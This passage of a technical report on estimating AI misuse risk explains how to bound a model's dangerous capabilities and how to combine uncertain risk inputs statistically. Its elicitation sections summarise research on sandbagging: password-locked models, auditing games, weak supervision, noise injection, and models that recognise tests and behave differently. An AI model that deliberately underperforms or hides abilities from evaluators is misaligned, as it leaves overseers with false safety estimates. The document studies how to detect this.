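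But Google DeepMind's remark is about the best use of effort, and a developer who claims a conservative estimate has to meet a stricter standard. Matching the attacker's effort gives something closer to a best estimate than a conservative one. Developers can also easily afford to outspend novices who have a few thousand dollars. Against stronger attackers, they can rely on advantages that money doesn't easily buy, such as staff who trained the system and correct answers to train it on. Similarly, when testing safeguards, Shah and colleagues recommend telling the attacking team exactly how the safeguards work to make up for its smaller effort. Developers then have to include any remaining risk in the margin.

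### Fine-tuning on the task

Prompts often fail to bring out an ability, so the next step is fine-tuning, or training the system further on examples of the task. Researchers can check how well this works by hiding an ability in a model and trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which answered well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password on five kinds of task, including programming, maths and multiple-choice questions.

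A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single one could do so on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked the ability on others.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners ran a harder test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. A blue team of three or four people had to find those two. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It found one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another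 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly, up from one.

Fine-tuning was much better at recovering ability than at exposing sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration raised the first sandbagging model above the performance it showed with the password. The blue team ran out of time before it could train the second model on the task where it underperformed, but a later analysis found that the same method would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. Sandbagging was harder to detect because training also improved harmless models, one of which gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions.

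These false alarms matter less for an upper bound, since the analyst needs the highest score but not the reason it rose. Some of the gains were artefacts. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated game. Counting such wins overestimates ability, which errs on the safe side when estimating misuse risk.

The training has to be on the task in question. Taylor and colleagues found that when a model underperformed on only one task, training it on other tasks didn't recover its ability on that one. Training the models not to refuse didn't recover any ability either. These results are less encouraging than the earlier one, in which training on one group of problems also recovered ability on another.

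The final game also included only two sandbagging models, both built from Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning recovered the ability in both, but by the zero-failure bound, two successes are compatible with a method that fails up to 78% of the time.

### Recovering ability without an expert's answers

Demonstrations may be unavailable for the most worrying abilities, because nobody may be able to do the task as well as the AI system. Ryd and colleagues studied this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). Their red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers to questions in maths, science and programming. The blue team had only much weaker models and ten answers known to be right with which to supervise it.

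The table gives the results as reported in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. "Weak" and "very weak" refer to the supervising model.

| Method | Share of true ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on a very weak supervisor's answers, maths | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
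| Reinforcement learning alone, maths | Almost none in nearly all runs |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for answers that the supervisor likes. Used alone, it mostly taught the model to write more convincing wrong answers. After fine-tuning, the model at least tried to answer correctly, so reinforcement learning could reward those attempts.

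Analysts can use these shares in the same way as a grader's sensitivity. If a method recovers at least 88% of a system's true ability and the system then scores 30%, its ability is at most

0.30 / 0.88 ≈ 34%.

With the 40% recovery rate, the bound would be 75%. In either case, the analyst has to assume that the method works as well on the new system as it did on the planted ability.

Other methods change the model's internals. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Noise normally makes a model worse, but many sandbagging models improved before they got worse. One unmodified model, which had not been told to underperform, also improved. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game and got ambiguous results, including false positives.

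Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, gave four models general-knowledge questions, first with instructions to answer correctly and then with an incentive to answer wrongly. They compared which attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, were active together in the two cases, and switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads. When the models were told to answer correctly, switching off the selected heads lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

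They also used two models with planted abilities from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues. One was password-locked, and the other had undergone circuit-breaking. Information about the heads improved existing ways of recovering the abilities. However, the method starts by comparing honest answers with sandbagged ones, and testers may have no honest answers if a system sandbags on its own initiative.

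### Plotting the score against effort

Once testers have a set of methods, they can plot the score against effort and see whether the score levels off. The figures below are invented.

| Hours of elicitation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 30% | 26% |
| 200 | 36% | 32% |
| 400 | 39.6% | 38% |

Each time the effort doubles, system A's gain is 0.6 times the previous one. If this continues, the remaining gains add up to

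3.6 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 5.4 points,

so the score approaches 45%. System B gains 6 points with every doubling and shows no sign of levelling off. It has nearly the same score as A after 400 hours, but the curve gives no upper bound on its ability.

Even A's plateau applies only to the methods the testers used. Two plateaus in the experiments with planted abilities were far too low. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their models on answers from a mediocre model, performance stayed below the true level no matter how many answers they added. In the experiment by Ryd and colleagues, a tester who plotted maths scores against hours of reinforcement learning would usually have seen a flat line near the sandbagged score.

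Testers should therefore plot each method separately and give little weight to a plateau unless the same method has recovered planted abilities on similar tasks. A plateau also shows nothing if the test has run out of hard tasks, which was part of the problem with METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Adding a margin for later improvements

People keep finding better ways to use AI systems after release, so the bound has to cover methods that don't exist yet. According to Shah and colleagues, developers usually set a safety buffer in months or in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). They then choose a test result that would show the system is still at least that far from the dangerous level.

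A developer could base the size of the margin on its own older systems by testing them again with current tools. Suppose one system solved 30% of tasks at release and 42% a year later. It is better to compare odds than percentages, because a bound on the odds can't push the score above 100%. The odds of success rose from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 0.42/0.58 = 0.72, a factor of about 1.7. If the largest factor for any older system is 2.5, the margin for system A starts from its projected score of 45%:

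0.45 / 0.55 × 2.5 ≈ 2.05,

which corresponds to a score of 67%.

If the new system is like the n older ones, the chance that its improvement exceeds their largest improvement is again 1/(n + 1). A developer with five older systems has a one-in-six chance of setting the margin too low, and would need 19 older systems to reduce that chance to 5%. The new system may also be unlike the older ones. A 20-fold improvement like the one on CyberSecEval 2 would raise a system's score from 5% to 100%, and a margin based on improvements in ordinary years would not cover it.

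The developer should record the basis for the margin: the methods and hours that went into the tests, the attackers whose effort the testing was meant to exceed, the older systems used to set the factor, and how long the margin should last. A reviewer can then tell when a new tool or technique has invalidated the margin.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI took several of these steps in August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can change a model whose weights are public, so its refusals provide little protection. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained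 it to solve hacking competition problems in a programming environment.

The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High", a level of dangerous capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached that level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss-120b, or nearly as well.

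This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because OpenAI trained directly for the dangerous tasks and used training software that few attackers could match. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence, because if OpenAI's tests understated what o3 can do, gpt-oss could perform worse than o3 and still be above the High level.

An open-weight model also needs a larger margin than a model the developer hosts. When someone discovers a better elicitation method, the developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests and restrict access. OpenAI can't recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded, so its bound would have to allow for every improvement in elicitation for as long as people use those copies.

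### When a system recognises the test

Elicitation can succeed during a test and still fail to show how a system behaves afterwards. Ryd and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that could tell training from real use. The Decoder reports that, with the very weak supervisor, the share of ability recovered by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly in training but kept the ability to sandbag in real use. Dividing a score of 30% by the 36% recovery rate gives an upper bound of 83%, compared with 34% when the model couldn't tell the difference.

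The problem affects current commercial systems too. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting to them. An analyst would have to know how often the system recognised a test to correct its score for this.

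Suppose a system solves a share S of the tasks and recognises a share r of them as tests. In the worst case, it fails every task that it recognises, so all its successes come from the others. If the two groups are equally hard, its success rate when it doesn't recognise a test is at most

S / (1 − r).

A system that scores 30% and recognises 40% of the tasks as tests could succeed up to 50% of the time in real use. Testers might estimate the recognition rate by looking for remarks about tests in the system's written reasoning, but a system can recognise a test without mentioning it. If they miss a third of the tasks the system recognises, the true rate is 60% and the bound rises to 75%. At 70% recognition, the bound reaches 100%, so the score no longer limits the estimate.

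Testers can lower r by making the prompts, software and background information match real use as closely as possible. Ryd and colleagues conclude that training should be indistinguishable from deployment. This is harder to verify for more capable systems, so developers should measure recognition again for each new system.

### Whether planted hiding is easier to undo

Most of the encouraging results come from models that researchers taught to hide an ability, usually with a short round of extra training. A small amount of further training may undo this, but it might not work on a system that hides an ability because of goals it acquired over its whole training. Taylor and colleagues warn of this in their own results, and Greenblatt and colleagues chose artificial examples partly because only a few natural ones were known.

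Some direct evidence supports the objection. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tested recovery methods on models that sandbagged because their standing instructions told them to. The methods worked mainly by making the models worse at following those instructions and did not give them any aversion to sandbagging, so they might not work on a system whose sandbagging doesn't depend on its instructions. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success with an easily persuaded model is weak evidence about more capable ones. They built a test model that resists recovery much better than earlier ones.

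Natural sandbagging could be easier to deal with in some respects than sandbagging that a red team trains in. A system that decides to underperform may reveal its plan in its written reasoning, whereas Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the behaviour in directly, so there was no reasoning to read. Ryd and colleagues' red team also knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it, but an accidental sandbagger wouldn't have that advantage. The model that improved with noise had not been told to underperform, which hints that a method can carry over to natural sandbagging, but this is only one case.

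Tests with planted abilities are useful mainly for ruling out methods. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers planted, an analyst has no reason to trust it to recover one that might have arisen naturally. The objection is right that success proves less, since a method that recovers planted abilities may still miss natural ones. Analysts should include the most resistant models available and base the bound on the lowest recovery rate, not the average. Even then, they are assuming that this rate holds for a system that may be sandbagging for its own reasons.

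### When to accept the bound and when to assume the ability

An upper bound on ability is defensible for a stated group of attackers and a stated period if:

- the testers used a version without safeguards that performs as well as the released one on harmless tasks;
- they fine-tuned it on the dangerous task itself, or on a close stand-in, with correct demonstrations or a supervision method that has worked without them;
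- their effort and advantages exceeded those of the attackers, including what attackers can learn from one another;
- the score levelled off under methods that have recovered planted abilities, and the test still had tasks that the system failed;
- the system rarely recognised the test, or the analyst corrected for it;
- the bound includes a margin for later methods, and the developer can restrict the system when the margin expires.

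These conditions can realistically be met for a hosted system of moderate ability and attackers with few resources. They are much harder to meet for a frontier system, especially if the attackers are governments or the system might be trying to mislead its testers.

The pipeline should treat the ability as present if the score is still rising when the testers stop, if the system recognises most of the tests, or if nobody can provide correct answers and weaker supervision has not worked on comparable tasks. It should do the same if independent evaluators can test only the version with safeguards but attackers may obtain the weights. A few suspicious signs, such as a score that jumps when testers add noise, should also be enough, because the blue team's record in the AISI game suggests investigators can't reliably tell sandbagging from innocent failure.

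In a pipeline like SaferAI's, assuming the system has the ability means using the experts' estimates for a system that can do the hardest task they considered, whatever the tested system scored. Suppose the experts gave the 100 criminal groups a 0.03 probability of success at the measured level of skill and 0.06 at the highest level. Using the higher probability would raise the expected yearly loss from $15M to $30M. If the tested system might be able to do harder tasks than the experts considered, $30M isn't an upper bound either, and the experts need to estimate the probability of success for a more capable system.

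## Combining the parts into one figure

An analyst can multiply a bound on the AI system's ability by estimates of the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they do. The result may be far too high or far too low, depending on whether the errors in the inputs tend to occur together.

### Adding up the chances of error

Suppose an analyst sets upper bounds on three inputs, each with 95% confidence. If the estimate rises with every input and the pipeline has left out no scenario, the calculated risk can be too low only if at least one bound fails. The chance of that is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

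P(at least one fails) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15.

Suppose three bounds each hold with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, which is 15%, so the joint confidence is at least 85%. This rule, called the union bound, holds however the errors are related, because the sum double-counts any case in which two bounds fail. If the errors are independent, the joint confidence is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so assuming independence adds only 0.7 percentage points.

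For 95% confidence in the result, the chances that each bound is too low have to add up to no more than 5%. If the analyst divides the 5% evenly, three inputs need bounds with about 98.3% confidence each, and ten inputs need 99.5%. Ten bounds at 95% each would guarantee only 50% confidence in the result. The analyst can also divide the 5% unevenly, for instance by allowing 3% for uplift, which is the hardest input to bound, and 1% each for two inputs with good records.

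Every uncertain part of the pipeline uses up some of this allowance for error. If a developer bases the margin for later elicitation methods on five older systems, there is a one-in-six chance that the margin is too low. The union bound then gives at most 83% confidence that the overall estimate isn't too low, even if every other part is perfect. Assuming that attackers face no safeguards uses up none of the allowance, because that assumption can't underestimate risk. An expert's assurance that a value is "conservative" can't be used in this calculation unless it comes with a probability.

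### How pessimism compounds

The union bound gives the minimum confidence, and the true confidence can be much higher. The Safety Directors Forum describes a radiation dose calculation that multiplies the amount of radioactive material, the fraction released and a factor for how much the plant's defences remove. If each of these three values is ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate, and the Forum expects most safety professionals to call that overly conservative.

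To see how excessive it is, take three independent factors that follow log-normal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution and the factors themselves have long upper tails. Each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median. In powers of ten, each 95th percentile is 1 above the median. The spreads of independent factors add as squares, so the product's 95th percentile is

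√(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 ≈ 1.73

powers of ten above its median, and 10^1.73 is about 54. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 10³ = 1,000 times the median, nearly 19 times too high for a 95% bound. It is about the 99.8th percentile, because it lies √3 × 1.645 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations above the middle.

The union bound guaranteed only 85% for the same calculation because it counts a failure whenever any input exceeds its bound. In most of those cases, the other two inputs are well below their bounds and the product stays under 1,000.

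*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how multiplying the same upper percentile of several independent inputs gives a higher percentile of the product. The size of the increase depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Even small margins compound when there are many inputs. SaferAI's ransomware scenario has ten factors. If ten factors were independent and log-normal, with each 95th percentile only twice the median, multiplying the 95th percentiles would give 1,024 times the median of the product. The product's true 95th percentile would be about 9 times its median.

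These results all assume that the factors are independent. If the three wide factors are fully correlated, they all reach their 95th percentiles together and 1,000 is exactly right. The table gives results for correlations between these extremes, assuming that the logarithms of the factors are jointly normal and that every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between factors | 95th percentile of the product, as a multiple of its median |
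|---|---|
| 0 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 281 |
| 0.75 | 548 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

An analyst who dismisses 1,000 as absurd therefore needs a reason to think that the factors are close to independent.

Full correlation isn't always the worst case. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) multiplies two log-normal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and calculates the probability that the product exceeds 14. The probability is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, and a strong positive dependence can double it. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Running the simulation with every correlation from −1 to +1 doesn't cover this range, because correlation describes only one simple kind of dependence. For instance, two quantities might be unrelated most of the time and rise together only in a crisis.

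### When multiplying probabilities gives too low a result

Dependence causes a different problem when the inputs are the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. If three steps have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 and are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006.

But the attackers who get through the second step may be the same ones who get through the first and third. The probability that all three steps succeed can then be as high as the smallest of the three, 0.1, which is 17 times higher. This limit is a Fréchet bound. For two events, Ferson gives it as

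max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F)).

The dependence can matter without being extreme. Imagine that 10% of attackers are skilled and succeed at the three steps with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The other 90% are much less likely to succeed, so the averages across all attackers are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Almost all the successful attacks come from the skilled group, and the overall probability of success is about 0.044, about seven times the 0.006 we would get if the steps were independent.

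SaferAI's pipeline multiplies conditional probabilities, which gives the right answer if the experts estimate each step only for attackers who have passed the previous ones. In the extreme case above, the conditional probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and their product is 0.1. An expert who gives 0.1 for the second step because a tenth of all attackers could manage it has mistakenly counted attackers who failed the first step. Analysts can check for this mistake by asking experts to describe the attackers who remain at each step.

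Estimates for alternative routes are much less sensitive to dependence. When an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, the probability of success is at most the sum of the routes' probabilities, even if the routes are dependent (the union bound). Murray and colleagues instead assume that alternative routes are independent. For three routes with a probability of 0.1 each, this gives 0.271, while the sum is 0.3. The difference is small, so analysts can use the sum.

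### What makes AI risks fail together

Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, according to Touzet and colleagues. Yet AI systems create several reasons for errors and failures to coincide:

- The same attackers attempt every step, and their skill affects all of them.
- One jailbreak may defeat several safeguards, especially if the developer built them from the same AI model.
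- Every copy of an AI system has the same weights, so an input that fools one copy will probably fool the others.
- A system that recognises tests or sandbags may score too low on every capability test at once.
- Experts may share a mistaken belief. SaferAI's five simulated experts are all the same language model, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The estimate of remaining risk can depend heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 20%. If they fail independently, 2% of requests get past both. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, 10% do. The 100 criminal groups have an uplift of $5M a year without safeguards. If uplift falls in proportion to the requests blocked, the remaining uplift would be $0.1M a year with independent failures and $0.5M with overlapping ones. A developer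 who wants to use the lower figure should test both safeguards against the same attacks and count how often both fail.

A shared cause can also raise the average loss without changing the average of any input. Murray and colleagues point out that more people may attempt attacks when success becomes likelier, but their pipeline doesn't model this link. Imagine a 20% chance that criminals share a reliable way of using the AI system. If they do, 200 groups attack with a 0.06 probability of success. Otherwise, 75 groups attack with a probability of 0.0225. The averages are still 100 groups and 0.03, which would suggest a loss of $15M. The correct average is

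0.2 × $60M + 0.8 × $8.4M ≈ $18.8M.

SaferAI's method can represent such a cause as a "common parent" in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. The simulation first samples whether criminals share the method, then samples the number of groups and their probability of success based on that result. When analysts can't identify the cause, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that links several distributions without changing any individual distribution. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity.

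Their simulation does account for one shared cause, because it draws all the factors in a run from the same expert. Suppose one expert puts each of three factors at 1 and another puts each at 10. Using one expert's answers for all three factors gives products of 1 and 1,000, which average about 500. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 5.5³, or about 166. Using the same expert throughout a run keeps a pessimist's answers together, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

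### What a simulation covers

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids most of the compounding, since it rarely draws extreme values for every input at once. The analyst can run it many times and take the 95th percentile of the results. In SaferAI's pipeline, each run gives the expected loss for one set of input values, so the spread of the results shows uncertainty about the expected loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

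The simulation needs a probability distribution for every input, and analysts may not know enough to choose one. Ferson asked a mailing list of risk analysts for the product of two quantities, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Of the 55 who replied, about two-thirds gave the range from 0.06 to 0.20. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of them treated every value in each range as equally likely. If the two quantities are also independent, the 95th percentile of the product is about 0.172. But the product could be as high as 0.20, so a conservative analyst should use 0.20.

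When each run is expensive, nuclear analysts often use a rule based on the statistician Wilks's work in 1941. According to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, the German nuclear safety institute introduced it to the field in the early 1990s. The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure bound. The chance that n independent runs all fall below the true 95th percentile of the results is 0.95ⁿ, so the largest result exceeds that percentile with confidence

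1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 59 runs, this is 95.2%. The number of inputs makes no difference, because the argument concerns only the results. It also works for a distribution of any shape, provided the runs are independent draws from it. An analyst with fewer runs could instead fit a normal distribution and calculate its 95th percentile, but Blatman and colleagues warn that this can give too low a bound when the data are skewed.

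The largest of 59 results is usually well above the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found an overestimate of about 41% for a normal distribution. The overestimate can be much larger for distributions with long tails. For the product of the three wide log-normal factors, the 95th percentile is 54 times the median, but half the time the largest of 59 runs will be more than about 240 times the median.

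With more runs, an analyst can use a less extreme result. NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* uses the same arithmetic to compare computer programs with experiments. It requires 93 data points before an analyst can use the second most extreme and 124 before using the third. With 92 points, the analyst must still use the most extreme, which gives 99.1% confidence when only 95% is required. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls these whole-number steps a major limitation of the method. SaferAI's calculation takes little enough computing to run 100,000 times, so it doesn't need Wilks's rule. The rule would suit a pipeline in which each run involved a long simulated attack by AI agents.

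A 95th percentile also gives little information about rare dangers. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes an imaginary device with 2,500 cells, a few of which exceed a safety limit. In 45 of 100 repetitions, a test of 90 randomly chosen cells found no violation. That would be expected if just under 1% of the cells were unsafe, and a test aimed at the 95th percentile is not designed to find them. When rare disasters account for most of the expected loss, the analyst needs to calculate their contribution separately.

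Wilks's rule covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the simulation. If they treat correlated inputs as independent, give an input too narrow a range or use the wrong formula, the 95% confidence applies to the simulation's output but not to the actual risk. More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct these mistakes.

### Using averages for most inputs

As a shortcut, the Safety Directors Forum recommends using values near the 95th percentile for two inputs and averages for all the others. It adapted the advice from a bulletin by the safety analyst Kamiar Jamali, who suggested bounding values for "one or two" inputs when analysts can't fully assess the uncertainties. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, argues that the average is the best single value for an uncertain input. In a skewed distribution, the average moves to a higher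 percentile as the uncertainty grows. The average of a log-normal factor is at about the 58th percentile when the factor's 95th percentile is twice its median, and at about the 76th when the 95th percentile is ten times the median.

The table applies the shortcut to the three wide factors.

| Values used | Multiple of median | Percentile if independent | Percentile if fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
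| Three averages | 19 | 89th | 76th |
| One bounding value, two averages | 71 | 96th | 84th |
| Two bounding values, one average | 266 | 99th | 91st |
| Three bounding values | 1,000 | 99.8th | 95th |

If the factors are independent, one bounding value is enough to reach the 95th percentile. But for the ten narrower factors, one bounding value reaches only the 87th percentile and two reach the 94th. If the wide factors are fully correlated, even two bounding values fall short of the 95th.

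Averages are also a problem when factors are correlated, because the product of the averages equals the average of the product only if the factors are independent or their dependencies cancel out. If the three wide factors are fully correlated, the average of their product is about 6,800 times the median, rather than 19 times, because a few enormous values dominate it. This exceeds even the 95th percentile, which is 1,000 times the median, so a pipeline that never reports less than the average would have to use 6,800.

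The shortcut is therefore useful for checking nuclear dose calculations that have become far too pessimistic, but it is too weak to support a claim that an AI pipeline is conservative. An analyst who uses it anyway should give the bounding values to the most uncertain inputs. Inputs that share a cause should all get bounding values, since they are likely to be high together.

### Combining the inputs for the 100 criminal groups

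The best estimate of the groups' yearly loss with AI was $15M. Suppose the analyst is sure that each group makes 10 attempts, but is unsure of the other three inputs:

| Input | Average | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 100 | 150 |
| Probability of success | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Damage per success | $0.5M | $1M |

Multiplying the bounds gives

150 × 10 × 0.05 × $1M = $75M,

with at least 85% confidence by the union bound. The shortcut gives $30M with a bounding value for damage alone, and $50M with bounding values for damage and the probability of success.

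If each input follows a log-normal distribution, the 95% upper bound on the yearly loss depends on what the analyst can assume about their dependence:

| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| The inputs are independent | $36M |
| The inputs are fully correlated | $75M |
| Nothing is known about their dependence | $128M |

The last figure comes from raising the confidence in each input to 98.3%, so that the union bound guarantees 95% overall. The shortcut's $30M is too low under every assumption, and its $50M is high enough only if the inputs are independent or weakly correlated.

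A developer who reports $36M has to justify treating all three inputs as independent, which is difficult because an AI system that makes attacks easier may also attract more attackers. Reporting $128M avoids this problem, but the estimate may be high enough to block a safe system.

A better option is to keep a separate bound for the least understood input and simulate the rest. The NRC took a similar approach before it allowed fully realistic calculations. NRC's *Item C-4* records that in 1983, the agency's staff planned to let companies use statistical analysis to relax every conservative assumption except those that the rules required. Here, the analyst could bound the probability of success with 97.5% confidence, at about 0.056. A simulation of the number of groups and the damage per success, also taken to its 97.5th percentile, gives about 2.6 times their average product. The combined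 bound is

100 × 10 × 0.056 × $0.5M × 2.6 ≈ $72M,

and the union bound guarantees 95% confidence. The analyst has to justify independence only between the number of groups and the damage per success. The probability of success can depend on either of them in any way.

If the number of groups and the damage also share a cause, the analyst should add that cause to the simulation or bound both inputs separately. If the capability tests can't establish an upper limit on what the AI system can do, the bound of 0.056 has no basis, and the analyst has to use at least the 0.06 that the experts gave for the highest level of skill.

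## Comparing the whole pipeline with what happened

Every part of a pipeline can pass its own test while the combined estimate is still too low. One possible cause is a shared factor that pushes several inputs up together, which tests of single parts can't detect. Another is a mismatch in definitions. Suppose police count only the attacks that victims notice, and record 10 a year by each of the 100 criminal groups. Experts give a 0.03 probability of success for any attack, noticed or not. Multiplying these inputs gives 30 successes a year, but if each group really makes 40 attempts, the expected number is 120. A reference test of either input would miss the error, because each is accurate by its own definition.

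A whole-pipeline test can catch such errors even if nobody suspected them, because it compares the final estimate, or one close to it, with an observed outcome. If the pipeline predicted 30 successful attacks in a year and insurers paid for 110, some part of the pipeline is wrong, even if nobody yet knows which.

### Why there are so few outcomes

Actuaries can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modelling has no equivalent check, because the catastrophes it is meant to anticipate haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, which has more data than the other fields they consider, the records are too unreliable for a good check. Waiting until enough disasters had happened to validate a pipeline would also defeat its purpose.

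A few years without a disaster are very weak evidence. Suppose a pipeline puts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and a critic believes it is 1 in 50. The chance of five quiet years is

0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% if the pipeline is right, and 0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4% if the critic is right.

Someone who started with equal odds on the two views should still give the critic's view a 48% probability after five years without a catastrophe. Ruling out the critic's figure with 95% confidence would take about 150 such years, by which time the AI systems, the attackers and the pipeline would all have changed. A single catastrophe in the first year would favour the critic's view by 20 to 1.

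Jackson and colleagues describe two partial substitutes. Analysts can check whether a pipeline is stable, for example by seeing whether the inputs keep the same order of influence when different experts supply the numbers. This shows where errors would matter most, but a pipeline that is always ten times too low can still be stable. The more promising proposal is to test pieces of the pipeline with randomised controlled trials. Researchers give some novices an AI system and others none, measure how many complete a task, and compare the result with the pipeline's estimate. They must do this before anyone feeds the result into the pipeline, because a trial can't test an input that analysts have already set to match it.

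Such a trial covers several parts at once, including the AI system's ability, people's skill in using it and the experts' judgement about what people achieve with it. It leaves out how many people would make a real attempt and how much damage they would do.

### How banks count breaches

Banks have far more outcomes to compare, because their trading desks make or lose money every day. A bank's value at risk (VaR) is the daily loss that its model predicts it will exceed on only 1 day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, requires banks that use their own models to compare VaR with the loss on each of the last 250 trading days. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

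A sound model should have 2.5 breaches a year on average. If days are independent and the true chance of a breach is p, the chance of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The table adds up these chances for each zone, using figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
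|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model therefore lands in the amber zone about one year in nine. A model that underestimates losses twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result, and one that does so three times as often has a 13% chance. Lowering the limit would catch more bad models but also reject more sound ones. If a single breach meant rejection, 92% of sound models would fail. The Basel Committee concluded that no single threshold would make both errors rare, so it created the amber zone, in which supervisors ask for more information before they decide.

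Two of the committee's rules would transfer easily to AI. A day counts as a breach if the bank can't calculate the VaR or the loss, so a bank can't lower its breach count by losing data. Banks also have to count breaches twice, once using the actual profit or loss and once using a hypothetical result that assumes the bank kept the previous evening's positions all day, as the model does. They then use the higher count. If they used only the actual result, fees and trades during the day could hide an error in the model.

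AI developers face the same problem when they change a system after assessing it. Suppose a developer estimates the harm a system will cause over the coming year, then blocks a dangerous use in March. Low harm by December doesn't validate the estimate, because the developer assessed the system without the block. It would be fairer to compare the estimate with the harm in January and February alone, or to compare the harm after the block with an estimate for the patched system.

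### Counting breaches for an AI pipeline

VaR is a threshold for one day's loss, so a single day's loss can breach it. Most AI pipelines estimate expected yearly harm, which is an average, so a single year's harm can exceed it without counting as a breach. For example, if there is a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $10 million a year. That estimate is correct even though the loss is zero in most years and 100 times the estimate in the others.

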